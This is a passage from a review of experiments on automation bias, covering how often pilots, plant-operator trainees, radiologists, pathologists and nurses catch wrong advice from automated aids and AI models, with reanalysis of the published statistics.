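In her next experiment, Skitka tested several remedies that employers might use. Of the 144 students she recruited, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. She used the same simulation with four trials instead of eight, but kept the six silent events and six false directives.

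The experimenters told a third of the crews that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and another third that they must. They gave the remaining third the same instruction as the second, explained that people tend to rely too heavily on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and said how to avoid each. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

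Across all conditions, crews on average missed 1.85 of the six silent events and followed 3.25 of the six false directives, for catch rates of 69% and 46%. Neither the second person nor the "Verify" prompt had a measurable effect on either kind of error. The training affected only how often crews followed false directives.

| Instructions | False directives followed, of 6 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
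| Crews could check | 3.84 | 36% |
| Crews must check | 3.31 | 45% |
| Crews must check, and learned about the bias | 2.59 | 57% |

The crews given ordinary instructions caught incorrect output at almost the same rate as the students in the previous experiment, so that finding was repeated in a new group.

Skitka reports that the crews who learned about the bias did better than both other groups, but her means and standard deviations don't fully support this. She gives an F of 12.80 for the effect of training, where F compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them. With 32 crews per group, we calculate that F should be about 3.8. That is still enough to distinguish the bias training from ordinary instructions, but not from a plain instruction to check. The plain instruction may still have helped, since its effect compared with ordinary instructions could have been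 anything from about 0.4 more false directives followed to about 1.5 fewer.

It is also unclear whether the training made crews better at recognising false directives or only more suspicious of every directive. Skitka reports only errors for this experiment, not how often crews rejected correct prompts.

The failure of the "Verify" prompt is easier to understand, because the prompt appeared with every directive, right or wrong, and so could not help crews tell which ones to check.

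More surprisingly, the second person made no difference. If each person independently missed 31% of the silent events, a pair would miss only about 10%. But the experimenters also gave the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to stand in for navigation and radio duties, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A colleague who only had to check the aid might well have caught more.

Social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, may also have played a part. In an earlier experiment that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when watching for brief flashes on a screen. According to Aviation Today, she and her colleagues suggested that people may loaf in the same way when their partner is a computer, which would include a student flying alone with the aid.

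Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the crew experiment as *Automation bias and errors* (2000) and again found that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A likely reason is that people can check a directive when it appears, but to catch a silent failure they have to scan the instruments the whole time, and a short talk about bias doesn't make that easier.

### Professional pilots

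All of these participants were students with at most ten minutes of practice. The experiment with the false engine fire, described at the start, tested whether professionals do better. Mosier and colleagues had 25 glass-cockpit pilots fly simulated airline routes, on displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and planted several failures. Some were silent, such as when the automation didn't carry out an instruction and gave no warning. The pilots missed about 55% of these flight-related failures, compared with the students' 41%. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the pilots' experience didn't keep them from missing many of the failures.

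The pilots did even worse with the false fire message. Virtually all of them shut down the healthy engine, according to Aviation Today, so the catch rate was close to zero. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Asking professionals how they would respond to a doubtful warning is therefore a poor substitute for testing them with a false one.

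Some pilots also remembered evidence that had not existed. When they described how they had decided, they recalled seeing the other signs of fire that they would have expected, although the simulator had shown none. This makes it harder to find out why they shut the engine down. A pilot who never looked at the gauges and a pilot who looked and misread them might both sincerely report having seen confirmation. (In Skitka's later studies with written scenarios, where nobody had to go looking for the conflicting evidence, students showed no general preference for the automated source, which makes a failure to look the likelier explanation for the students at least.)

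The sample is small because each of the 25 pilots saw only one false fire. Even if all of them had shut the engine down, the true catch rate could have been as high as 11%. The 55% miss rate for silent failures is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 73% if each pilot had met only one such failure. Having several failures per pilot narrows the interval only partly, because careful pilots tend to catch more than one.

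Aviation Today also cites a study by other researchers in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically. Unlike the false fire message result, this one includes a comparison with pilots who had no automated advice, so the difference of 50 percentage points is a measure of the equipment's influence. The article doesn't say whether shutting down the engine was correct, so it is unclear whether this is also a difference in catch rates.

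### Holding pilots to account

Mosier and colleagues also tested whether pilots would check more if they expected to answer for their performance. Imposing this accountability on some pilots and not others had no significant effect. In a later look at the data, however, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

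*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same pattern in two parallel experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. Nobody assigned the feeling of responsibility at random, so the pattern doesn't show that this feeling makes people careful. Conscientious people may be more likely both to check and to say that they feel accountable. The pilot experiment also imposed accountability, a test that could establish a cause, but found no effect. Employers who tell staff that they are responsible for an aid's errors impose accountability in much the same way, so they can't assume that the staff will come to feel it.

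The results for professional crews were even less encouraging than those for student crews. While Skitka was running her student crews, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tested two-person crews of pilots in a more realistic simulator. They had no group of pilots flying alone, so they could compare the crews only with pilots from earlier experiments. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) reported in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* that crews still made both kinds of error and still had false memories of engine-fire cues. Neither display prompts nor training about the bias helped. Training was the only remedy that had worked with students, and this result is a good reason not to rely on it for professionals.

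### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, varied the pattern of the aid's failures, whereas the experiments above kept its reliability fixed and varied the people or their instructions. In two experiments with 40 participants in total, people did a simulated flight task in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the system missed.

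For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose automation alternated caught about 82% of its failures, compared with about 33% for those whose automation stayed constant.

The automation was equally reliable on average in the two conditions, so its error rate can't account for such a large difference. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes, which suggests that people with the constant system gradually settled into checking it less. Those with the changing system had repeated reminders that it could get worse. A person's catch rate for an aid therefore depends on how its failures arrive as well as on how many there are. (Whether more reliable aids generally lead people to catch fewer errors is a matter for the analyses that pool many studies.)

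In the other experiment, participants did no steering or fuel management and only watched the gauges. They caught failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or changing. So the participants in the main experiment could have recognised the failures if they had been looking, but they were focused on tasks that needed attention more often than the gauges did.

This weakens the case for calling their behaviour complacent, despite the paper's title, because someone with two other tasks has good reason to check less. A system that missed 44% of malfunctions surely deserved more attention than a 33% catch rate implies. It is harder to say whether the more reliable system did too, because that depends on how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with an error in steering or fuel.

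The experiment also measured only how often participants caught failures. They had nothing to do when the automation corrected a malfunction, so it could not measure how often they accepted correct output. The 82% and 33% are best compared with Skitka's 59% for silent events, not her 35% for false directives. Her aid was silent on only six events in 100, yet her students caught more than the participants with constant reliability did. Differences in the displays, or in how obvious each failure was, could easily explain this, so none of the three figures should be taken as the normal rate at which people notice silent failures.

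### Controllers and a conflict detector

Air traffic controllers look for aircraft on converging paths, and an automated aid can help by predicting conflicts. Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), tested such an aid with experienced, fully qualified controllers. The simulated airspace followed Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots and controllers share decisions about routes. This makes traffic harder to predict, so controllers would need the aid more.

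When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. Skitka's students also performed better with an aid, but their workload did not fall. In a second experiment, where the aid was imperfect, controllers detected a particular conflict better without it than with it.

The same reversal appeared in the student simulation, where people with the aid did better on events it announced and worse on events it missed. It matters here because the controllers were fully qualified and had spent years doing the aid's task by hand, and their unaided performance showed that they had the skill to find the conflict. But the comparison covers only one conflict, and a different one might have been easier or harder to spot, so it is better evidence that the aid can reduce detection than of how much it does so in general.

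### Failures in a simulator and in service

In all of these experiments except perhaps the controllers', people encountered failures far more often than they would at work. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12% of events in her first experiment. It was wrong on about 24% in her crew experiment, if those trials had as many events each, because she put the same number of errors into half as many trials. The automation in the 1993 experiments missed at least one malfunction in eight, which would be unacceptable for a fire-warning system in a real aircraft.

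People who are used to failures in experiments probably catch more of them than they would in real operations. Pilots in a simulator generally expect something to break, even if the experimenter has not warned them.

Other features of a simulator may work in the opposite direction. A student who presses the wrong button harms nobody, and a pilot may shut down a simulated engine more readily than a real one. The simulator experiments can't show how large these two effects are or which is larger. Pilots' responses on real flights are the obvious evidence to check.

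Experiments with more realistic error rates would need far more simulator time. In Skitka's first experiment, the 40 students with the aid went through about 4,000 events between them, including 480 planted errors. If the aid had been wrong once in 1,000 events, there would have been only about four errors to study. Collecting 480 errors at that rate would take 480,000 events, or more than 5,000 hours in the simulator.

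## Process control experiments

Operators in the control room of a nuclear or chemical plant supervise equipment that mostly runs itself. When a part fails, they have to identify it while keeping the plant stable. Software can suggest a diagnosis, which they can check against the plant's instruments. A wrong diagnosis differs from the false engine-fire message because the plant really does have a fault, so an operator who rejects the diagnosis still has to find the right one.

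### The simulated plant

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have studied this task with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a version in which five subsystems regulate oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Nine faults can occur in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, such as a blocked valve, a leak or a defective sensor. When one does, a red master alarm comes on and the operator has to choose a repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. The alarm turns green if the order was right; otherwise it stays red and the operator has to keep controlling the subsystem until the right repair is complete.

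The automated aid displays a diagnosis with the alarm. To check it, the operator clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a graph of recent values, and the reading appears for ten seconds. Each fault has its own pattern of symptoms. Two readings are enough to confirm the simplest diagnoses, and others need three or four. The hardest need two readings and two test adjustments to the system, because two faults would otherwise look the same. The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

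Because readings stay hidden until someone clicks on them, the computer's log shows which ones each operator opened before ordering a repair. The researchers worked out in advance which checks each diagnosis required, so they could calculate a second measure alongside the catch rate:

share of necessary checks made = necessary checks the operator made ÷ checks needed to confirm the diagnosis

An operator who opens three of four necessary readings scores 75%. Few studies of complacency define so clearly how much checking a task requires. The standard is strict, though, because it requires operators to fully confirm every diagnosis, regardless of how reliable the aid is or what other work they have.

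### One wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to diagnose the faults by hand and tested their knowledge. They gave 42 of them the aid, told them it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly over three 40-minute blocks and got the next one wrong. Each student with the aid saw only one wrong diagnosis, so the experiment measured how people respond to a first failure.

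| | Students with the aid (42) | Students without it (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults | about 100% diagnosed correctly | 91% diagnosed correctly |
| The fault the aid got wrong | 57% rejected the wrong diagnosis | 93% diagnosed correctly |

Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, so 57% caught the error (95% confidence interval about 42% to 71%). Since 13 of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly, most of those who followed the aid could probably have found it themselves. The students accepted close to 100% of the aid's correct diagnoses, so those who caught the error weren't suspicious of everything it suggested. The group distinguished correct from incorrect advice much better than the students in Skitka's first flight simulation.

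The arithmetic used for Skitka's flight simulation also applies here. The aid improved diagnosis by about nine percentage points when it was right and worsened it by about 36 when it was wrong, assuming that everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis found the right one. It would therefore stop helping overall if it were wrong about one time in five, the same break-even point as in Skitka's simulation. The match is partly luck, because with only 14 unaided students, the loss could have been anything from about 8 to 52 points, which puts the break-even point anywhere from 15% to 54%. The calculation also leaves out that students who used the aid worked faster and reported less workload.

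Each of the 42 students used one of three versions of the aid. The first only gave a diagnosis, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student approved. Of the 14 students in each group, six, seven and five respectively followed the wrong diagnosis. The researchers had expected more errors with more automation, but groups this small could reveal only a very large difference. They cite an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft, in which wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended a response, so it remains unclear whether more automation leads to more errors.

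### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who made the error, only seven had skipped any of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. A supervisor who audited only the log of readings would have found nothing wrong with how those 11 students worked.

The students had also checked thoroughly while the aid was right. On average, they made 93.5% of the necessary checks, from 97.6% for the simplest faults to 91.1% for the hardest. Over time they opened fewer readings that were useful but not essential, while the share of necessary checks held steady. They seem more likely to have learned to check efficiently than to have become complacent.

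The students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who followed it spent no longer than before. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who followed it looked at the readings without taking them in. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Anyone who notices a contradiction will look for longer, so the extra time may show only who noticed, not why the others didn't.

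They ran a second experiment with 88 other engineering students, partly to find out what such people had seen. All of them used the version of the aid that carries out the repair. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. The experimenters then asked the student what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings compared. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported on the same 88 students, so the two publications count as one experiment.

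Of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six hadn't made all the necessary checks, and four had made them all but couldn't correctly report what they had seen. The other student had seen the contradiction but followed the aid anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason.

Three of the four who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right. In fact it was much lower. This resembles the pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that the simulator had never shown. The students might also have seen the low flow and then misremembered it to fit their decision, but the questions came immediately afterwards, which left little time to forget. The questions weren't too hard either, since only four of the 77 students who caught the error failed to recall all the necessary readings. (Catching an error does give people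 a reason to remember it.)

Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had made every necessary check. If this proportion held elsewhere, a rule that just made people check the right instruments could prevent only about half of such errors.

### Experience of failure

The second experiment also tested whether an earlier failure makes people more careful. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave them either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one used to measure the catch rate. The other students had the same runs of correct diagnoses but no earlier failure.

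Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail earlier followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The difference is statistically significant, but it depends on very few people. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no measurable difference. Among students who had not seen an earlier failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. Even the longer run lasted only about two hours, so it can't show how people respond after months of reliable service.

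After the early failure, students' trust in the aid, as they rated it, fell sharply and then rose slowly as it gave more correct diagnoses. But over the 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen it fail made 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. This lasting effect on behaviour fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

The benefit may be limited to the kind of failure people have already experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 23 engineering students on an earlier version of AutoCAMS. In training, about half of them had an aid that stayed silent during two of ten faults. The others heard the same warning that the aid might fail, but theirs worked perfectly. In the main session, the aid correctly diagnosed 11 of 14 faults, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed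 the last.

At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. At the second, the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the first group had learned from experiencing one missed alarm.

None of this seemed to help with the wrong diagnosis. Seventeen of the 23 students followed it, in roughly equal proportions from the two groups, even though the aid had already failed twice in that session. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but an exploratory analysis found that they didn't watch the plant more closely while the aid was silent. Students therefore seem to learn about alarms and diagnoses separately, which fits Meyer's distinction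 between compliance and reliance. However, the 23-student experiment was small enough that it could have missed a moderate benefit.

The catch rates for a wrong diagnosis vary widely, even though all of these students came from the same university and used nearly the same simulation.

| Experiment | Students with the aid | Correct diagnoses before the wrong one | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Catch rate |
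|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 11, plus two missed alarms | 17 | 26% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 | 18 | 57% |
| Second experiment, no earlier wrong diagnosis | 44 | 5 or 20 | 9 | 80% |
| Second experiment, one earlier wrong diagnosis | 44 | 5 or 20 since the earlier one | 2 | 95% |

Manzey and colleagues also cite a training experiment from the same laboratory in which 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis, close to the 20% in the third row.

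Differences in checking probably explain part of the range. The students in Bahner's experiment opened 60% of the relevant readings on average. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89%, and those who followed it 49%. These percentages are of all relevant readings, not just the necessary ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the 93.5% in the later experiment. Preparation may also have mattered. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted students to the second experiment only if they passed a 45-minute practical test, whereas the students in the first experiment had only a written one. But nobody randomly assigned students to different amounts of preparation, so its effect is a guess.

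### When the contrary evidence is in plain view

Only one student in the second experiment knowingly chose the aid over the instruments. Skitka tested this choice directly in three studies with written scenarios, in which students could see that the computer and the gauges disagreed and how reliable each was. Students who still preferred the computer would be discounting contrary evidence rather than overlooking it.

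In the aircraft scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down. Skitka varied the reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. Reliability was 50%, 80% or a higher level, listed in her report as 90% in some places and 99% in others. Choosing the computer scored +1 and choosing the gauges scored −1.

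The average was 0.01, so students chose the computer about half the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 55%, so any overall preference was probably slight. Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, however far away the airport was.

Individual averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka takes as a sign that some people lean towards gauges and others towards computers. This bias may have been limited to the third of choices in which the two sources were equally reliable. Someone who followed the more reliable source in all the other choices would average exactly +0.33 if they chose the computer in every tie, and −0.33 if they chose the gauges.

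Skitka's other two scenarios had one source recommending action and the other indicating that nothing was wrong. In one, 69 students decided whether to stop a car that might have lost its oil pressure. In the other, 61 students played a shift supervisor at a nuclear plant and decided whether to shut down a reactor that might be overheating. The averages were again close to zero, at −0.01 and 0.04, but this time students showed a strong preference for action, whichever source recommended it. At the nuclear plant, they chose the computer about 68% of the time when it recommended a shutdown, and the gauges about 69% of the time when the gauges indicated one.

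This preference also depended on the risks. Students were more inclined to shut down the reactor if leaving it running might release radioactivity. In the car scenario, they favoured stopping in a safe neighbourhood but showed no clear preference in a dangerous one.

Pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message may have done so partly because rejecting the message meant doing nothing, and they preferred to act. That preference can't explain the errors in AutoCAMS, where a student who rejected the diagnosis still had to order a repair.

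Skitka concludes that people follow false directives mainly because they don't look for other evidence. The AutoCAMS experiments support her view that few people notice a contradiction and dismiss it, but they also show that some people look at the evidence without taking it in. Her scenarios couldn't have detected this group, because she made sure that every student understood the conflict before choosing.

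### From students to plant operators

There is very little evidence on licensed nuclear and chemical plant operators. The participants in the AutoCAMS experiments were engineering students, and the "shift supervisors" in Skitka's scenario were students making choices on paper. None of these results measures how often licensed operators catch incorrect output, and they give little reason to expect a rate closer to 26% than to 95%.

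Manzey and colleagues argue that engineering students are fairly similar to the people who operate such systems, and that AutoCAMS is more complex than most laboratory tasks. They acknowledge that participants had only a few hours to develop habits that take months or years to form at work. An operator who has seen an aid work for a year may check it less than any of these students did. But licensed operators also know their plant far better than someone with a day or two of training, and might recognise an abnormal reading at once.

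Experience alone is unlikely to solve the problem. In their review of earlier studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They conclude that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Taken literally, the second conclusion is hard to reconcile with the fall from nine errors to two among students who had met a wrong diagnosis. But those students had seen the aid fail rather than only being told that it might, and two of them still followed it the next time.

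Operators might do better if their written procedures listed the readings that would confirm a diagnosis. This would help operators who skip checks more than those who open a reading without taking in its value. The students already knew which readings to open and usually opened them. A better procedure might require the operator to write down each reading next to the value that the diagnosis predicts. The students who reported normal nitrogen flow would then have had to notice that it was low, or record a false value. None of these experiments tested such a procedure.

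Professional operators also work in crews, while the AutoCAMS students worked alone. Adding a second person made no measurable difference in Skitka's flight simulation, but both people could see the aid's directives. The unaided group's 13 correct diagnoses out of 14 suggest having one crew member diagnose the fault before seeing the aid's answer. The crew would lose some of the time the aid was meant to save, but someone would be much more likely to dispute a wrong diagnosis.

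The most direct test would be to plant one wrong diagnosis during licensed operators' regular simulator training. A precise answer would require many crews, because forty operators in crews of four would provide only ten independent results. Even if all ten crews caught the error, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

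## Experiments with clinicians given right and wrong advice

A radiologist checking software's assessment of a mammogram already has the evidence, the X-ray image, on the screen, whereas the AutoCAMS students had to open hidden readings. Radiologists grade these images on the BI-RADS scale, where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly. We calculated the d′ column ourselves.

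| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The first column of percentages is an acceptance rate, because when a suggestion is right, the correct grade is the suggested one. The second column is a minimum catch rate for wrong suggestions. A radiologist who gives the correct grade can't have followed a wrong suggestion, but a radiologist can also reject the suggestion and still give a wrong grade, for example by choosing 3 when the true grade is 2 and the software suggests 4.

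*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee radiologists, avoided this problem by counting how often a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. The catch rate is one minus that share.

The inexperienced radiologists departed from about 20% of the right suggestions and gave the correct grade despite about 20% of the wrong ones. They weren't simply copying the suggestions, but on these figures they could hardly tell right ones from wrong ones. The true d′ would be somewhat above zero if they sometimes replaced a wrong suggestion with another wrong grade.

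It is harder to tell how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, says that accuracy collapsed even though the images were identical. But each radiologist saw right suggestions on some mammograms and wrong ones on others, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 70% of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions correctly on their own, those suggestions lowered their accuracy by 50 percentage points. If they would have graded only 40% correctly, the drop was 20 points. Measuring the radiologists' unaided accuracy on the same images would settle this. It would also show whether the right suggestions helped, because the radiologists might have graded 80% of those mammograms correctly without them.

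### Unaided readings of the same images

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked harmless variations in the arteries as aneurysms (bulges in an artery). The table shows how often readers rated scans with these false findings as unremarkable.

| Readers | Without AI | With the false AI finding |
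|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |

The inexperienced readers' catch rate was about as low as in the mammogram experiment, but here we can see how much of the failure came from the AI. Without the AI, they would have raised some suspicion about 37% of these scans. Its false findings increased that to 77%.

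The three groups also did equally well without AI, so the difference between them lies in how they responded to its findings. But each group produced only thirty readings, from three readers looking at ten scans, so one unusually stubborn or trusting reader could change the result a good deal.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, had 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers look for injuries in X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant received three examinations at random from a set of 21, and each examination had several images. The AI model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21. For each image, participants answered first without AI help and then again after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the model. After the last image in each examination, they saw the model's diagnosis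 and percentage confidence and gave a final answer.

| | AI right: before and after | Change | AI wrong: before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% → 57.3% | +13.0 | 59.0% → 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% → 65.2% | +14.7 | 68.6% → 64.3% | −4.3 |
| All | 49.2% → 62.6% | +13.4 | 62.3% → 57.5% | −4.8 |

There were only two possible answers, so accuracy after a wrong diagnosis from the AI is the same as the catch rate, which was 57.5% overall. The changes in accuracy don't show how often people switched answers, because switches in opposite directions partly cancel out. Students reported changing their minds after 32.7% of the AI's diagnoses, and qualified radiographers after 19.3%.

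The qualified radiographers' accuracy rose from 50.5% to about 65% on the examinations the AI got right and fell from 68.6% to about 65% on those it got wrong. Without the baselines, the similar final figures would suggest that they had ignored the AI. The baselines also show that the AI's errors happened to fall on examinations that people found easier.

However, the "before" figures come from 746 judgements of single images and the "after" figures from 245 judgements of whole examinations, so they aren't fully comparable. An injury may be visible from only one angle, so people would probably have become more accurate after seeing every image, even without the AI's diagnosis. The 13.4-point gain therefore probably overstates how much right diagnoses helped, and the 4.8-point loss probably understates how much wrong ones hurt. Rainey and colleagues asked for an unaided judgement of each whole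 examination just before showing the diagnosis, but left those answers out of the analysis.

Because of the same mismatch, the break-even calculation from the flight simulation gives a strange result here. Taken at face value, the changes imply that the AI would help until it was wrong about 74% of the time, compared with about 20% in the flight simulation. If seeing every image were worth five points on its own, the figure would drop to about 46%. Both estimates are weak because only 92 of the final judgements followed a wrong diagnosis. Participants also started at 52% accuracy on a yes-or-no question, barely better than guessing, and many viewed the X-rays on a phone.

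### The denominator in the pathology study

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a much smaller effect, an "automation bias rate" of 7%. The 28 participants, nearly all qualified pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images without help and then, at least two weeks later, judged them again with estimates from a real AI model, including its real errors.

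An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least that share of tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the estimate moved across the 25% threshold to agree with the model. The model was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38.

The 7% is 38 divided by 560 assessments. Those 560 include every assessment in which the model was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow, and those in which the pathologist was wrong from the start, so had no right answer to give up. If the model were seldom wrong, the percentage would be low even if pathologists followed every one of its errors.

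The more useful denominator is the number of assessments with wrong advice, which Rosbach and colleagues don't state in the article. Every participant saw the same 20 images, so each image on which the model was on the wrong side of 25% produced 28 pieces of wrong advice. There were 38 switches, so there must have been at least two such images, which puts the denominator at 56 or more.

| Images on which the model was wrong | Pieces of wrong advice | Share that turned a right answer into a wrong one |
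|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 68% |
| 4 | 112 | 34% |
| 6 | 168 | 23% |
| 10 | 280 | 14% |

The model was highly accurate on roughly half of the images, and it could make a large error on the others without crossing the 25% line. Ten is therefore a reasonable upper limit, and the rate was probably at least 14%, twice the published figure. The researchers have released the participants' data, which would give the exact number. Subtracting even the exact rate from 100% would not give the catch rate, because the rate leaves out errors that the pathologist had already made alone and the model confirmed.

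Some of the 38 switches may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since a pathologist who estimates 27% one week may well estimate 23% two weeks later.

Pathologists gave the model's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference may overstate how well they could tell good advice from bad, because the cases where the model was closer include a disproportionate number of unusually poor first estimates. In those cases, a second attempt would tend to be closer to the truth, and so closer to a good model estimate, even if the pathologist ignored the model.

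Estimates were more accurate on average with AI. Without a time limit, the mean error was 13.6 percentage points when clinicians worked alone and 11.7 when they used the model. But when estimates crossed the 25% threshold that decides which test a patient gets, more switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An aid can therefore improve the average estimate and still do harm by making the choice of test worse.

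Half of the assessments had a ten-second countdown. Participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times in each condition, but the average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it. They also moved further towards the model's estimates under time pressure, which could explain the larger errors.

### Written advice

A wrong diagnosis with written reasons can sound as plausible as a right one. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested how well clinicians tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through a paid survey panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model, and accepted or rejected the recommendation.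 Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, and a physician had checked that all 21 were right or wrong as intended.

Participants accepted 568 of 680 correct recommendations, an acceptance rate of 84%, and 374 of 748 incorrect ones, a catch rate of 50%. These rates count 50 unanswered cases, all from a version of the task with a 45-second limit, as rejections. Without them, the acceptance rate is 87% and the catch rate 48%. Either way, d′ is about 1, so participants could tell right advice from wrong moderately well, but they were reluctant to reject advice.

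Participants should have been encouraged to check the recommendations, because after every case they learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost ten points. The first wrong recommendation came after four right ones, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. The average over all the wrong recommendations was slightly higher, so there is no sign that repeated failures made people better at catching them. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, a single earlier misdiagnosis cut the number of students who followed the next one from nine to two. The comparison is loose because later cases may have been harder.

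Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, even before they learned which recommendations were wrong. They still accepted half of the wrong ones. Lee and See described this gap between trust and reliance.

The 50% figure doesn't measure how much the advice misled anyone. Most participants were nurses, whose usual work doesn't include diagnosing patients alone, and Choudhury and colleagues say they weren't testing diagnostic skill. A nurse who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have done no better without it. The same people would need to diagnose some of the cases unaided before we could call this automation bias.

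*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a large language model was wrong. According to Sánchez, the physicians had received training in AI literacy and still followed erroneous advice. Training therefore doesn't remove the problem, but the trial can't show whether training reduced it, because every physician had been trained. Sánchez also cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

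Physicians can also fail to benefit from a good model. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92%. The trial reported final scores, not decisions about particular outputs, so it doesn't show how often physicians rejected correct advice. They may never have seen the answers that earned the model 92%.

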